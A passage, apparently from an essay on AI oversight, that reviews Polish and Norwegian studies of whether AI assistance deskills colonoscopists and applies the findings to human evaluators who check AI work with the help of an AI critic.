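*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish clinics by Budzyń and colleagues. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found cancer or at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they used AI for only some patients, and their detection rate in the 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%.

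The drop is what we would expect if the doctors had lost skill, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Zhou notes that the patients before and after differed, and that the published account doesn't make clear whether later patients were chosen purely at random for examination without AI, or report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, in whom the doctors found growths more often, so that difference can't explain the drop, though other differences might.

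In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
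|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group's unaided performance changed significantly after they stopped using it. In the Polish study, the odds of finding a growth fell by about 31%, adjusted for differences between patients. The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting drop of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. As a group, they also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

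The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once people stop using AI. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when AI marks the growths for them, which is one possible cause of any such loss.

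An evaluator who uses a critic most days and works alone only during an occasional check is more like the Polish doctors, so even a temporary effect would matter. It would be present whenever the developer relied on her to check the critic. It could also make the critic look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for trials of AI in colonoscopy, where doctors working without AI may do worse because they are used to having it.

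There is still little clinical evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested for a loss of skill. The Norwegian trial is a second such study.

Developers could test evaluators by regularly giving them work without the critic, but they would need many tests to notice a moderate decline. The Polish study used 1,443 examinations to detect a drop of six percentage points. Leike estimates that one person needs three hours to review a research paper, so the same number of unaided reviews would take over 4,300 hours. Developers could reduce the time by planting several errors in each paper, if the planted errors resembled those AI systems make.
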